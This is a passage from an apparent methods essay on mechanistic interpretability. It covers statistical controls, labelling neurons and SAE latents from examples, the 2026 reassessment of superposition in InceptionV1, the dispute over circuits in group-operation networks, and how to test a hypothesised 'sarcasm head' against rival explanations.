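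The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, to show what an uncorrected search produces. They don't expect these weak correlations to survive Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and they regard this as the easy case.

In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network. The researchers trained probes to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 copies with random weights. The probes on the trained model did far better than chance, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish them from the probes on the random copies in any layer. Correcting for the number of layers wouldn't have revealed this, because the signal in the random networks was real. The words in a review carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information can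 remain after random layers process them.

A result can pass this comparison. When the probes predicted parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies. The comparison can also take fairly little compute, since 20 random copies are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or .048.

### Are the effects too large for chance to matter?

Interpretability researchers can argue that they don't need this correction because their effects are much larger than those in social neuroscience, and they are often right. The Bonferroni threshold rises slowly with the size of the search, from about 3.6 standard errors for 144 heads to 5.1 for 131,072 latents. If patching head 4 in layer 8 changes the output by 12 standard errors, the result will still be significant after any such correction. The argument is much weaker for a latent that activates on only three of the 50 sentences,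 or when most of the prompts share a template, which makes the standard error too small.

Every head contributes to the same output, so replacing almost any of them will change it a little. With 5,000 varied sentence pairs, most of the 144 heads might have effects that differ significantly from zero. In the joint paper, Vul similarly argues that most brain regions are probably involved in most tasks to some degree, so researchers need to compare effect sizes. Calling head 4 *the* sarcasm head requires comparing its effect with those of other heads.

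Suppose patching head 4 has an average effect of 0.80 and patching the runner-up has an average effect of 0.74, each with a standard error of 0.06. Both effects are more than 12 standard errors from zero. But if the difference between them, measured on the same sentences, has a standard error of 0.05, it is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Even that probably overstates the evidence for a difference, because the researcher picked head 4 for having the largest effect. The data support the claim that at least two heads matter, but provide little evidence that head 4 matters more than the runner-up.

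The rival can also be another group of components. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that a method can select a small set of neurons that predicts a behavior very well, even though other sets would too. Good prediction therefore doesn't show that the method has found a unique location. A researcher can check for this by excluding the selected neurons, repeating the search, and seeing whether a second set predicts the behavior almost as well.

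A latent that remains significant after correction may still have little effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents on one set of prompts using Benjamini-Hochberg, then changed those latents on a second set and measured the effects. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", their procedure selected 39 latents. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from .349 to .403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards because it showed this contrast, so it only illustrates the problem.

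For each latent, they calculated a gradient, as circuit searches do for edges. Across the four combinations of model and dictionary in their main results, when switching off a latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions from the correlation between latent and output were right in only 17 to 35 percent, though these could also be "no change". Latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation. So if the sarcasm researcher wants to steer the model, a gradient is a better guide than the search's p-value to which latents to try.

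## Deciding what a neuron or feature means from examples

After a search turns up a promising latent, the sarcasm researcher still has to decide what it responds to. Interpretability researchers usually decide this by looking at examples. For a neuron, latent or attention head in a language model, they read the passages that activate it most. For a unit in an image model, they look at the photographs that activate it most, or they use feature visualization, in which an algorithm starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to make the unit's activation as high as possible. They then name what the examples have in common, often without testing that interpretation further.

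### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose the researcher runs 10,000 sentences through GPT-2 small and already knows which ones are sarcastic. One latent gives these invented results:

| | Sarcastic | Not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 100 | 400 |
| Latent silent | 300 | 9,200 |

The latent has some connection with sarcasm, but a much weaker one than its top examples suggest. Of the 20 sentences that activate it most, 18 are sarcastic, so a researcher who reads only those will call it a sarcasm latent. But only 20 percent of all the sentences that activate it are sarcastic, and it does not activate on 75 percent of the sarcastic sentences. That 20 percent is still higher than the share of sarcastic sentences overall, which is 4 percent.

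The label could be too broad if the latent responds to mock praise but not to dry understatement. The researcher won't discover this by reading activating sentences, however many there are, because the understatement is in the bottom row. The label could also be too narrow. If nearly all of the 400 sincere sentences are complaints, the latent may respond to complaints in general, and most strongly to sarcastic ones. Most of those 400 sentences are among the weaker activations, so a list of top examples leaves them out.

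A researcher can also overlook a single concept that explains everything a unit responds to. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. A commenter on the online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* jokes about an observer who doesn't know what entropy is. The observer notices that a quantity rises in various situations, such as when two gases mix, and decides that it must be polysemantic.

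### How well people predict a unit's responses

If examples give people the right idea of a unit, people should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new images. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on an image-recognition network. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images (chance was 50 percent). With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they were right 92 percent of the time, and were also faster and more confident. Photographs worked better for both experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly chosen units.

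The task did not require a precise interpretation of the unit, because one photograph activated it very strongly and the other hardly at all. A participant who thought a dog-snout detector responded to animals in general would usually have chosen correctly.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They asked participants which of two square patches of a photograph would change the unit's activation more if it were covered. Crowdworkers and experts who had seen synthetic images were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 66 to 67 percent for participants who had seen other kinds of reference image, including photographs, and 60 percent for those who had seen none. The reference images therefore helped, but most of the participants' success came from what they could guess without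 them.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models using more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to predict. No model had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), a network from 2014, and the units of some of the newest models seemed harder to predict.

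In June 2026, a check of 50 features in Google's Gemma 2 found that 38 percent of the automated explanations failed, and that explanations by human experts scored lower than the automated ones. The automated explanations didn't necessarily capture the features' meaning better, because scores for written explanations commonly measure how well they predict when a unit activates. An explanation that lists many contexts can score well without identifying what those contexts share. An expert who names one idea loses points for every weak activation that doesn't fit it.

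An explanation of when a unit activates can also miss what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to output the word "John". The neuron activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its automated label, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention the name.

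### Cats, cars and V shapes

InceptionV1 also contains the most famous polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, which responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Both cases became standard evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones. The network could do this without much confusion if the features rarely occur together. If this hypothesis is right, researchers can learn little about how the network organizes concepts from a list of what activates a neuron. This is a large part of why they turned to sparse autoencoders.

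Cammarata, now at Goodfire, withdrew both readings in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata writes that the car-to-dog circuit was "the only one I ever saw", and knows of no other published example with the right shape. Researchers had shown superposition in small artificial networks, but they were relying on one example of a circuit in a real network.

The new reading is that 4e:55 detects V shapes. Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!", 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains how the team reached it. The training data contained many cats and dogs, so the older visualization method tended to add whiskers and fur to its synthetic images, whatever the neuron was responding to. The team adjusted the method so that its images activated the network more like real photographs do. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of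 water from a fireboat activated the neuron. The team also looked at what pushed its activation in the negative direction, and found that balls, wheels and round faces did.

Gao reports that the team traced gradients and switched off connections in the car-to-dog circuit, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Information about a car passes through them to the parts of the network that recognize cars and dogs.

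The evidence against the old interpretation is stronger for the circuit than for the neuron. If the network had stored the car among dog neurons, later neurons should read that combination to recover the car. Cammarata reports that none do. This failed prediction counts against the superposition account even if "facing the camera" is also wrong.

The evidence about 4e:55 consists mainly of better pictures. The flames and the fireboat show that "cats and cars" was a poor description, but not that "V shapes" is a good one, because the team may have arrived at that label by looking at these same images. The team also chose the settings that produced the synthetic images, and if a researcher adjusts such settings until the pictures make sense, the fact that they make sense is weak evidence. Borowski and colleagues also found that people learned less from synthetic images than from photographs.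 A direct test would use new photographs for which the two descriptions predict different responses. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a slice of pizza or a flock of geese in formation, and not to a flat-fronted van.

The team also tried to force superposition to appear. According to Gao, they cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. They found ten broader detectors rather than ten neurons that each responded to a mix of unrelated features. One detector, for curves and rings, replaced ten older detectors for curves at particular angles. This is good evidence that a network can save space by using coarser categories. But the test may have been unlikely to produce superposition, which is expected mainly among features that rarely occur together, because curves and circles appear in most photographs.

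Cammarata also reports that 99 to 100 percent of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret in a version of InceptionV1 with a more modern design. The original design still produces messy deep layers when retrained, so earlier researchers had not imagined the mess. Cammarata followed the least legible of these neurons through training and judged that they had come to respond to related things as well. The results for modern designs are hard to reconcile with the nine-model comparison, in which newer networks were no easier to predict than the original InceptionV1. Participants in that comparison used standard reference images and answered questions with right answers, whereas Cammarata's team had better tools and judged for themselves whether a neuron was legible. Giving participants the team's images and the old prediction task would show how much of the improvement is real.

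### One main job, depending on the threshold

The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range, and each side can mean something different. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two results, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

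Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90 percent figure depends on judgment. A footnote in the essay lists several things that change it, including how deep in the network the neurons are, the threshold for weak activations and what counts as one thing. For strong activations, in the sets Cammarata examined more closely, the share that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97 percent, but the samples were small. A 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 91 to 99 percent if the sample had been 100 neurons, and would start at about 84 percent with 32 successes out of 33. These intervals account only for sampling error, and a different threshold could move the estimate further.

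The same footnote describes a neuron for the *Titanic*. It activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which Cammarata treats as related. The neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions, until a closer look showed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier words. Cammarata says that people who examine such exceptions closely almost always find something like this.

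That may well be true, but confirmation bias would look the same. A researcher who expects neurons to be orderly investigates the apparent exceptions until a connection turns up, but doesn't investigate neurons that already seem to have one function, although a closer look might reveal a second. In 2020 the same habit would have worked in the other direction, since a researcher who expected unrelated concepts to share a neuron had no reason to keep looking for a link between cats and cars.

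The essay replaces superposition with what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training and those grow offshoots of their own. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. With enough steps, a determined reader could connect almost any two things in this way. The order of the steps makes the hypothesis testable. If the hypothesis is right, copies of the network saved during training should show the neuron responding to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself".

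The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It studies a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and groups a neuron's activations by their role in circuits instead of by topic. Most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest. But Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what the researcher treats as a single concept. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A reader who wanted to connect the two could point out that "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", or that Colorado has tornadoes.

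Their results are clearest for strong activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They focus on strong activations because these have most of the effect on later parts of the network. A label based on them should specify that the neuron is strongly active, as in "responds to Colorado when strongly active", which is a narrower claim than "the Colorado neuron".

### Support from other researchers, and objections

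Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE latents. This removes one practical reason for preferring SAEs, but a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody can label.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working through Anthropic and its Fellows program, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result does not directly confirm the new reading, because the question about 4e:55 concerned the inputs that activate a neuron. The "John" neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since password cracking has nothing to do with the Gospels, but it has a single function when judged by its output. Both descriptions are accurate, so a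 researcher who counts polysemantic neurons has to decide beforehand whether to judge them by input or output.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons partly by their strongest passages and automated descriptions. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons chosen using entirely wrong labels would be unlikely to do this well, although a label can be useful without being exact.

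Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with part of the new view. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the lists of numbers passed between layers, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a researcher could be correct about neurons but wrong to conclude that the whole network is easy to read.

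*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this doesn't contradict Cammarata's claims about modern designs. Inneratom-ai checked 23 other models and found that the companion paper's sparsity figure did not carry over to them. Testingthewaters adds that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished designs.

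*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects other reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

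Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent are estimates of different things. A researcher could correctly label every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and says that some people have taken the claims too far.

Cammarata and colleagues make a good case that researchers gave up on neurons too early, and that the car-to-dog circuit never deserved its influence. Their case for the 90 percent figure is much weaker. Cammarata prefers to consider each neuron individually and is wary of applying standard rules to all of them. This may be a sensible way to explore, but it prevents another team from repeating the measurement and checking whether the results agree.

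### When looking is enough

Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that a young field needs qualitative evidence, and that such evidence can be very strong. Sometimes a researcher sees structure so rich that it could hardly be an artifact of the method, which Olah and Jermyn call the "signal of structure". Someone who sees cells through a microscope, for example, does not need a significance test to know that something is there. A single score can also hide patterns that a careful observer would notice, such as all the exceptions to a label coming before the word "boat".

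Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* that the field relies too much on intuition, and that this has already produced illusory progress. One of their examples is the study of single neurons that respond to only one class of image. Experiments had found that networks could do without much of this selectivity and still classify images well, even though it makes a neuron look important. They want researchers to start with intuition and then state a hypothesis that a specific result could refute.

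The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Observers in both 2020 and 2026 were right that 4e:55 responds in a structured way, which is the kind of thing Olah and Jermyn think people can see. They disagreed about what the neuron means, and both readings seemed convincing to people looking at the images that activate it most strongly. Looking at examples is a good way to find out that there is something to explain, but to choose between two explanations, researchers need a case where the explanations predict different responses, as Leavitt and Morcos recommend.

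### How to sample the evidence for a label

The sarcasm researcher can reduce most of these risks by changing which examples they look at.

1. **Choose units at random.** A claim about a whole layer needs a random sample, not the units that looked interesting. If all 30 units in a random sample have clear labels, up to about 10 percent of the layer could still lack them.
2. **Fix the rules first.** Decide what counts as active, whether the label describes inputs or outputs, and how related two topics must be to count as one. Write down a few borderline examples, such as Colorado and tornadoes.
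3. **Sample the full range of activation.** Divide the activating sentences into bands, read the same number from each, and weight the results by the size of the band. For the 500 sentences that activate the invented latent, this could give:

| Activation | Sentences in band | Sarcastic among 20 read | Estimated sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 50 | 18 | 45 |
| Middle | 150 | 4 | 30 |
| Weakest | 300 | 2 | 30 |

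The estimate is 105 sarcastic sentences out of 500, or 21 percent, close to the true 20 percent. Without the weighting, the researcher would get 24 out of 60, or 40 percent. If a unit can also have negative activations, the researcher should sample those too.

4. **Look for the concept where the unit is silent.** Collect sarcastic sentences without using the latent to find them, and count how many activate it. Take them from several sources, because, as Shone and Dunlap note, earlier work found that explanations of a neuron can change with the dataset.
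5. **Write near misses.** These are examples that differ from the label in one respect: sincere praise, plain complaints, exaggeration without sarcasm, and sarcasm without praise. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95 percent accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which contains few near misses.
6. **Include fake units.** Mix the strongest examples from two unrelated latents and ask people to name what they share, preferably without telling them which sets are fake. If they find a convincing theme in 40 percent of the fake sets, finding one in 90 percent of the real sets is less impressive than it sounds.
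7. **Revise the label and test it again.** If the near misses show that the latent responds to complaints, call it a complaint latent and write new near misses for that label. The old ones helped to form it, so they can't also confirm it.

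## Explaining a behavior with a circuit and testing rival explanations

A label describes what one component responds to. To explain why GPT-2 small continues "Oh great, another meeting. I feel so" with "tired", the researcher also has to describe how several components together produce that word. Suppose the search finds large patching effects for three heads, in layers 5, 8 and 10. The researcher checks which words each head attends to and writes an account in which the head in layer 5 brings in the unpleasantness of "meeting", head 4 in layer 8 compares it with the praise in "great", and the head in layer 10 uses the contrast to produce a gloomy next word.

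The search found three locations and three effect sizes, and the researcher added the descriptions of what each location does. As in the original study, a head that responded only to unpleasantness could produce the same effects. Both sentences in every pair contain "great", so the experiment can't show that the model compares anything with the praise. A circuit that stays the same across prompts and passes every statistical test could still fit both explanations.

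### Just-so stories

Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) is a children's book about how animals got their distinctive features, such as the leopard's spots. Scientists and philosophers borrowed the phrase to disparage untestable explanations of traits. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticized evolutionary biologists for the related habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. A researcher who assigns a function to every attention head just because it is on the list is doing something similar.

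In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Naomi Saphra uses "creationism" to mean explaining a trained network from its final state alone. A pattern in the finished network may be a leftover from early training that no longer matters, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never mattered. Saphra therefore asks researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training.

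In one of the essay's examples, Saphra's team trained text classifiers with many different seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalized differently. The team suspected that training runs were getting trapped in different regions. Another possibility was that one cluster contained only slower runs that would have joined the other with more training. The finished models were consistent with both explanations, so the team needed checkpoints from training to distinguish them. These showed that models near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

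Saphra doesn't claim that training history is always necessary, or that it is enough. Researchers can study the finished model alone to show that a neuron activates on a certain property, and they need interventions to support a causal claim.

### Two explanations of the same small network

The dispute over group operations that Barez and colleagues describe began with networks far simpler than GPT-2 small. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example was the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check all of them.

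The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and one formula describes it completely:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) × ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

For shuffles x and y, neuron i adds the numbers lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y), and ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. The neuron then raises or lowers the score of each candidate answer z by an amount that depends on uᵢ(z). Anyone can read these numbers, but researchers disagreed about what they do.

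Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Every shuffle can have a matrix, chosen so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer, which gives the right answer the highest score.

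The evidence looked strong. Two such families of matrices accounted for almost all of the input weights and 84.8 percent of the variation in the output scores. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to the product in the main family, the network's loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Removing parts that the explanation treated as noise did not hurt performance and often improved it.

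*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. It proposed that each neuron detects whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset. A coset is a set of shuffles with something in common, such as the 24 that move the fifth card to first place.

A neuron can do this by addition. Suppose one shuffle moves the fifth card to place *i*, and the next moves the card in place *j* to first place. Together they move the fifth card to first place only if *i* and *j* are equal. The neuron assigns −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five possible places *i*, and the opposite values to the same places *j*, so the total is zero only when the places match. When the total is positive, the neuron favors answers outside the coset. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so other neurons with reversed signs cover those cases.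 There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and the answers together identify the shuffle.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the five-card task. When they removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 98 or 99 percent in the other two. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. For example, a network that counts shared cosets would produce scores that correlate with the matrix predictions. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number.

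They then altered the networks in ways that should matter if the coset account was right, and got the results they expected. They wrote that only these experiments made them confident they understood the mechanism.

### The same results without cosets

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the alterations on networks that could not be using cosets. These networks had learned addition on a 53-hour clock, and because 53 is prime, this group has no smaller groups inside it from which to form useful cosets. The table gives average accuracy after each change.

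| Change to the network | Five-card shuffles | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.7% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise that raises the totals | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise that lowers the totals | 98% | 83% |

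The clock networks started with a higher loss, but every change had an effect in the same direction. The tests that had supported the coset account therefore also supported it in the clock networks, where it was false.

The absolute-value test is the most instructive, because Stander and colleagues had cited it as evidence that the matrix account could not explain. Replacing ReLU lowered the loss, which seemed peculiar to cosets. Wu and colleagues explain it with a line of algebra:

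ReLU(t) = (t + |t|) / 2

In their account of the network, the t/2 terms cancel in the sum of the neurons' contributions. Replacing ReLU with |t| therefore roughly doubles what is left, so a network that already gives the right answers becomes more confident in them.

Wu and colleagues then examined which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. For the main family of matrices, they found five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space. Shuffling the cards rearranges these arrows, and each neuron's weights come from a pair of them. Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that the weights come from the matrices. Stander and colleagues were also right about the cosets, because all the shuffles that send an arrow to the same place form a coset and give the neuron the same number.

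Neither team explained how the neurons combine to produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues left the ReLU step unexplained, and the coset description fits many different sets of numbers, including some that give wrong answers. In the new account, the contributions from all 25 pairs of arrows add up to a score that depends only on how a candidate answer differs from the correct one.

The arrows also explain a puzzle from the first paper, where networks learned one family of matrices much more often than another of the same dimension. The more common family needs at least 5 arrows, and so 25 pairs, while the other needs 10 arrows and 100 pairs. Each pair takes at least one neuron, so the second family requires far more neurons.

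Training history alone would probably not have settled the dispute. Chughtai and colleagues saw the matrix pattern emerge during training, and Stander and colleagues saw the coset pattern sharpen as the network began to generalize. A neuron built from arrows has both patterns, so either team could have taken the timing as support for its own explanation.

### A test that expectation cannot inflate

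Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into a guarantee about accuracy:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much it prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the preference is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

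A wrong explanation can make the guarantee too low but never too high, so a researcher who wants the explanation to be true gains nothing by interpreting the results generously.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 almost perfectly accurate networks trained on five-card shuffles. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks, and the coset explanation gave none for any of them.

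The high guarantees are strong evidence, but the scores of zero are harder to interpret. The coset explanation scored zero even though every network had the coset pattern, because the calculation assumed the worst case for everything the explanation didn't specify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of those assumptions may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. When their own explanation scored zero, they often found that the network really did differ from it, for example by missing pairs of arrows. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, so the dispute is settled for those and partly open for the rest.

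In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) begin their argument for continuous public review with this dispute. They say the first two results were hard to compare because the methods were inconsistent. But Stander and colleagues had deliberately used the same task and design, and the two main observations turned out to be compatible. A better explanation is that each team found a real pattern and mistook it for the whole mechanism.

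### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

A similar mistake can occur when researchers confirm an explanation by changing the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined causal tracing, a method researchers had used to find where a language model stores a fact. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. After the researchers added noise to the activations for "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time. The fact appears to be stored in the layers where this raised the probability again.

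ROME, a method for editing facts, changes weights in a layer chosen using average tracing results. It worked well, which seemed to support both the method and the idea behind it. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predicted editing success for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

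Edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last. A successful edit was therefore not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, since editing another layer would have worked too. This uniform success also left little variation for tracing to predict, but Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, where success varied more. Even in an editing task designed to resemble tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

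Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where an edit will work best. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. The same caution applies to steering, since a direction that makes the text sarcastic may have little to do with how the model detects sarcasm.

### An audit of published papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the identification assumptions behind published explanations. These are conditions that must hold for a result to support a particular causal claim. Researchers who use patching, for example, often assume that the patch doesn't activate a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use.

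Lin and Liu scored ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods. By their rubric, none contained a falsifiability test, though three had a sensitivity analysis, which counted as a partial one. Six papers discussed some of their identification assumptions, but none had a section on them. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the scoring, so the counts are not estimates for the field. The rubric was also demanding, since the kinds of experiments these papers report, such as removing a component, can contradict a paper's claims but did not count as full falsifiability tests.

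Two people then scored 30 papers, and again found no section on identification assumptions. This adds little evidence, because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and such a section would normally be in the main text. The two also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.52 on falsifiability. They judged that either 19 or 26 papers offered a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

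The dispute over card shuffles is better evidence for their main point, that a good validation score doesn't show which mechanism produced it. They want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They recognize that these statements could become boilerplate. But if the sarcasm researcher had to write "we assume that the head does not simply respond to unpleasant events", the missing experiment would be obvious.

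### Testing the sarcasm head against its rivals

The researcher can build the comparison into the study:

1. Write down at least two rivals to the preferred explanation. Include a dull one based on a surface feature of the text, and ask a skeptical colleague for another.
2. Go through the existing results and note what each explanation would have predicted. Set aside any result that all of them predict.
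3. Look for inputs or interventions on which the predictions differ, and run those experiments.
4. Run the same tests on a case where the preferred explanation is known to be false. If it passes there too, the tests are not specific enough.
5. Report which explanations survived, including those the researcher didn't favor.

Suppose there are three rival explanations. The head may respond to negative sentiment, to punctuation (a short exclamation followed by a comma), or to any contrast between good and bad. The table shows how strongly the head should respond under each one.

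| Test sentence | Sarcasm | Negative sentiment | Punctuation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh great, another meeting." | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| "The meeting was long and dull." | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| "Oh great, another holiday." | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| "I love spending my whole Sunday in meetings." | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| "The hotel was lovely but the journey was miserable." | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |

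The first sentence can't distinguish between the explanations. Each of the other four can rule out at least one, and together they give each explanation a different pattern of predictions. The researcher needs many varied sentences of each kind.

The researcher already has data for the third row, because those sentences are the sincere twins from the original study. The twins share their punctuation, so punctuation alone can't explain why patching between them changes the output. Punctuation could still explain why the head's 20 strongest examples look alike, if most of them begin with an exclamation and a comma.

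These sentences test what the head responds to. To test what it contributes to the output, the researcher can take its activation from "Oh no, another meeting. I feel so" and patch it into "Oh great, another meeting. I feel so". Both sentences complain about a meeting, so if the head carries only negative sentiment, the output should hardly change. If it carries sarcasm, the patch removes that signal, so the model should take "great" more literally and predict a more cheerful word.

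Suppose the original patch, from "holiday" to "meeting", had an average effect of 0.80. If the new patch has an effect of 0.75, negative sentiment is no longer a good explanation, but contrast still is, because "Oh no, another meeting" contains no contrast either. An effect of 0.05 would be strong evidence against the sarcasm explanation. Other heads might have compensated for the change, but they evidently did not in the original experiment.

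For the fourth step, the researcher could run all the tests on a head already known to respond to plain complaints. This head serves the same purpose as the 53-hour clock, and it should fail the tests.

### When more than one explanation survives

Several explanations of a behavior can be true at once, so researchers may object that testing them against each other is artificial. In the card-shuffling networks, the matrix pattern and the coset pattern were both real. But Wu and colleagues established this by working out how the two were related, and they found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Head 4 in layer 8 could likewise respond to all unpleasant events and respond more strongly to sarcastic remarks about them. The researcher should then report the size of each response, and drop the name "sarcasm head" if most of the effect comes from unpleasantness.

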